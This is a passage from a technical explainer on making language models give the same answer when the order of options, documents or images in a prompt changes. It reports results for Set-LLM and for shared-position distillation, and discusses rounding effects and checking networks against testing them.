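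The table shows Gemma 2B's accuracy on ARC after each step, with each version fine-tuned separately. The worst-order column gives the share of questions the model got right in every ordering.

| Gemma 2B on ARC, accuracy in % | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Positions removed | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Causal mask removed too | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Positions restored within items | 51.3 | 51.3 |
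| Attention between items blocked | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Same, with extra training on general instructions | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Removing only the positions left the model sensitive to order because the causal mask remained. The bag-of-words model did little better than guessing. The fourth step added 6.5 points on ARC and 2.6 to 4.1 on the other benchmarks. The extra training, on about 10,000 examples, added 7.3 points for Set-LLM but only 1.1 for the ordinary model, which suggests that the changed model needs training to adapt to the changes.

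The next table compares Set-LLM with an ordinary model trained the same way, and with that model's majority vote over all orderings. The last two columns give the average differences across the four benchmarks.

| | ARC: one run, random order | ARC: one run, worst order | ARC: vote | ARC: Set-LLM | Mean lead over one run | Mean lead over vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
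| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Set-LLM beat the vote in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and it needed only one run. Testing Gemma 2B on ARC took 365 seconds with Set-LLM, 358 with the ordinary model and 8,621 with the vote. But Set-LLM's lead nearly disappears in the two largest models, and differences of about a point are hard to distinguish from chance with one training run per model and 1,172 questions in ARC.

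The comparison again lacks a baseline that sorts the options and runs the model once. This baseline should score about as well as the ordinary model does with options in random order. For Gemma 7B, that would match Set-LLM without any change to the network.

Invariance doesn't explain all of Set-LLM's lead in the smaller models. Egressy and Stühmer also trained a Gemma 2B that kept the ordinary positions but had no causal mask in the prompt. This model was still sensitive to order, but it achieved about half of Set-LLM's gain over the ordinary model on each benchmark. That half must come from letting prompt tokens attend to later ones.

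All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models of at most 8 billion parameters. When Egressy and Stühmer trained Gemma 2B on one benchmark and tested it on the other three, Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases. Its performance on long documents or open-ended writing is unknown. Long lists could cause trouble because of how Set-LLM numbers token positions. With 30 documents of 100 tokens each, every document takes positions 1 to 100 and the question starts at 3,001, leaving a gap of 2,900 positions.

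Training also changes which answers the model gives. On ARC, Set-LLM agreed with the vote of the ordinary Gemma 2B on only 68% of questions. A developer would therefore need to repeat on Set-LLM any other tests done on the original model.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

The proof of equivariance assumes exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Egressy and Stühmer trained their models, whole numbers between 256 and 512 are spaced two apart. Adding 256 + 1 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding 1 + 1 first gives 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258.

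Attention adds up weighted vectors, so reordering the items causes rounding differences. Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistencies when they tested their models in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes more memory and time than lower precision.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the image-and-text models to which they applied shared positions. They asked the model 75 four-option questions, each with its options in all 24 orders, and counted the questions that got the same answer every time. The modified model is the version that blocks attention between options.

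| Same answer in all 24 orderings, % | 16-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit, fixed order of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 49.3 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Modified model | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |

Higher precision alone did not reduce the ordinary model's sensitivity to order, which comes from its structure. In the modified model, 32-bit arithmetic made all the answers match, although the probabilities still differed by less than one part in a million on average. Fixing the order of computation removed these differences. In that version, the software sorts the options by a hash of their text before each attention step, adds in that order, and then restores the original order. Developers who need identical probabilities can therefore keep the more efficient 16-bit format if they control the order of addition.

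### Shared positions and distillation for images and text

Cheng and colleagues tested four kinds of reordering: answer options, images, worked examples that pair an image with a text, and the image and the question. They used two datasets for each kind, so they ran eight tests on each of the three models. Qwen2.5-VL numbers the parts of an image along three axes, so they moved each image's starting point and kept the spacing inside it.

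Without training, the modified models gave more consistent answers in all 24 combinations of model and test, but their average accuracy fell in 18. The researchers then used distillation on about 1,600 questions to recover the accuracy. If p(y) is the unmodified model's probability for answer y and q(y) is the modified model's, training minimises

Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is zero only when the two agree on every answer. The training leaves the mask and position numbers alone, so the argument for invariance still applies.

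The table averages the eight tests.

| Accuracy, % | Ordinary: average over orders | Ordinary: right in every order | Vote over all orders | Modified, untrained: right in every order | Distilled: average over orders | Distilled: right in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
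| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 69.2 |

The changed structure produced most of the gain in the share of questions answered correctly in every order, and distillation added about three points. Without further training, the model trained to handle reordered options also improved on this measure when the researchers reordered images or worked examples.

The gains in average accuracy are less general than they appear in the table. Nearly all of InternVL's 3.5-point gain comes from one test, a set of 153 questions that compare two books, on which its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 80.4%. The comparison between distillation and fine-tuning on correct answers is also uneven, because fine-tuning updated all the language model's weights and sampled the order of the items at random, whereas distillation updated a few weights and used one order. The training target may therefore not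 explain the difference in results.

### Building in the property or checking a finished network

A proof that a network is permutation-invariant by construction uses only the network's structure, so it covers every prompt and every setting of the weights. Checking a finished network means proving, for its particular weights, that it always gives the same output for an input x and its reordering πx. The developer has to repeat this proof after any further training.

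An ordinary trained network would also almost always fail an exact check of invariance. Suppose a network trained on shuffled data to average two inputs learns to compute 0.499a + 0.501b. Swapping the inputs changes the output by 0.002 × |a − b|, so the network isn't invariant. A verifier could still prove the weaker property that a swap changes the output by at most 0.02 when both inputs are between 0 and 10. Deep Sets avoids the problem by applying the same φ to both inputs before adding, so training can change φ but can't give the inputs different weights.

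This check is easy because the network is one line long. For a language model with billions of weights and prompts of thousands of tokens, a proof about two copies is probably impractical, so testing is the realistic alternative. If 300 randomly chosen questions, each run in two random orders, show no change of answer, we can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 1%. This bound applies only to questions from the same source, and someone who searches for a bad ordering may still find one.

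Testing covers things the proof leaves out. The proof assumes that the software builds the mask correctly, that someone has marked the right items as a set, that no letters or numbers tie an item to its place, and that the arithmetic is exact. When Cheng and colleagues ran their eight tests in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the distilled models still changed their answer under some reordering on an average of 1.8% of questions.
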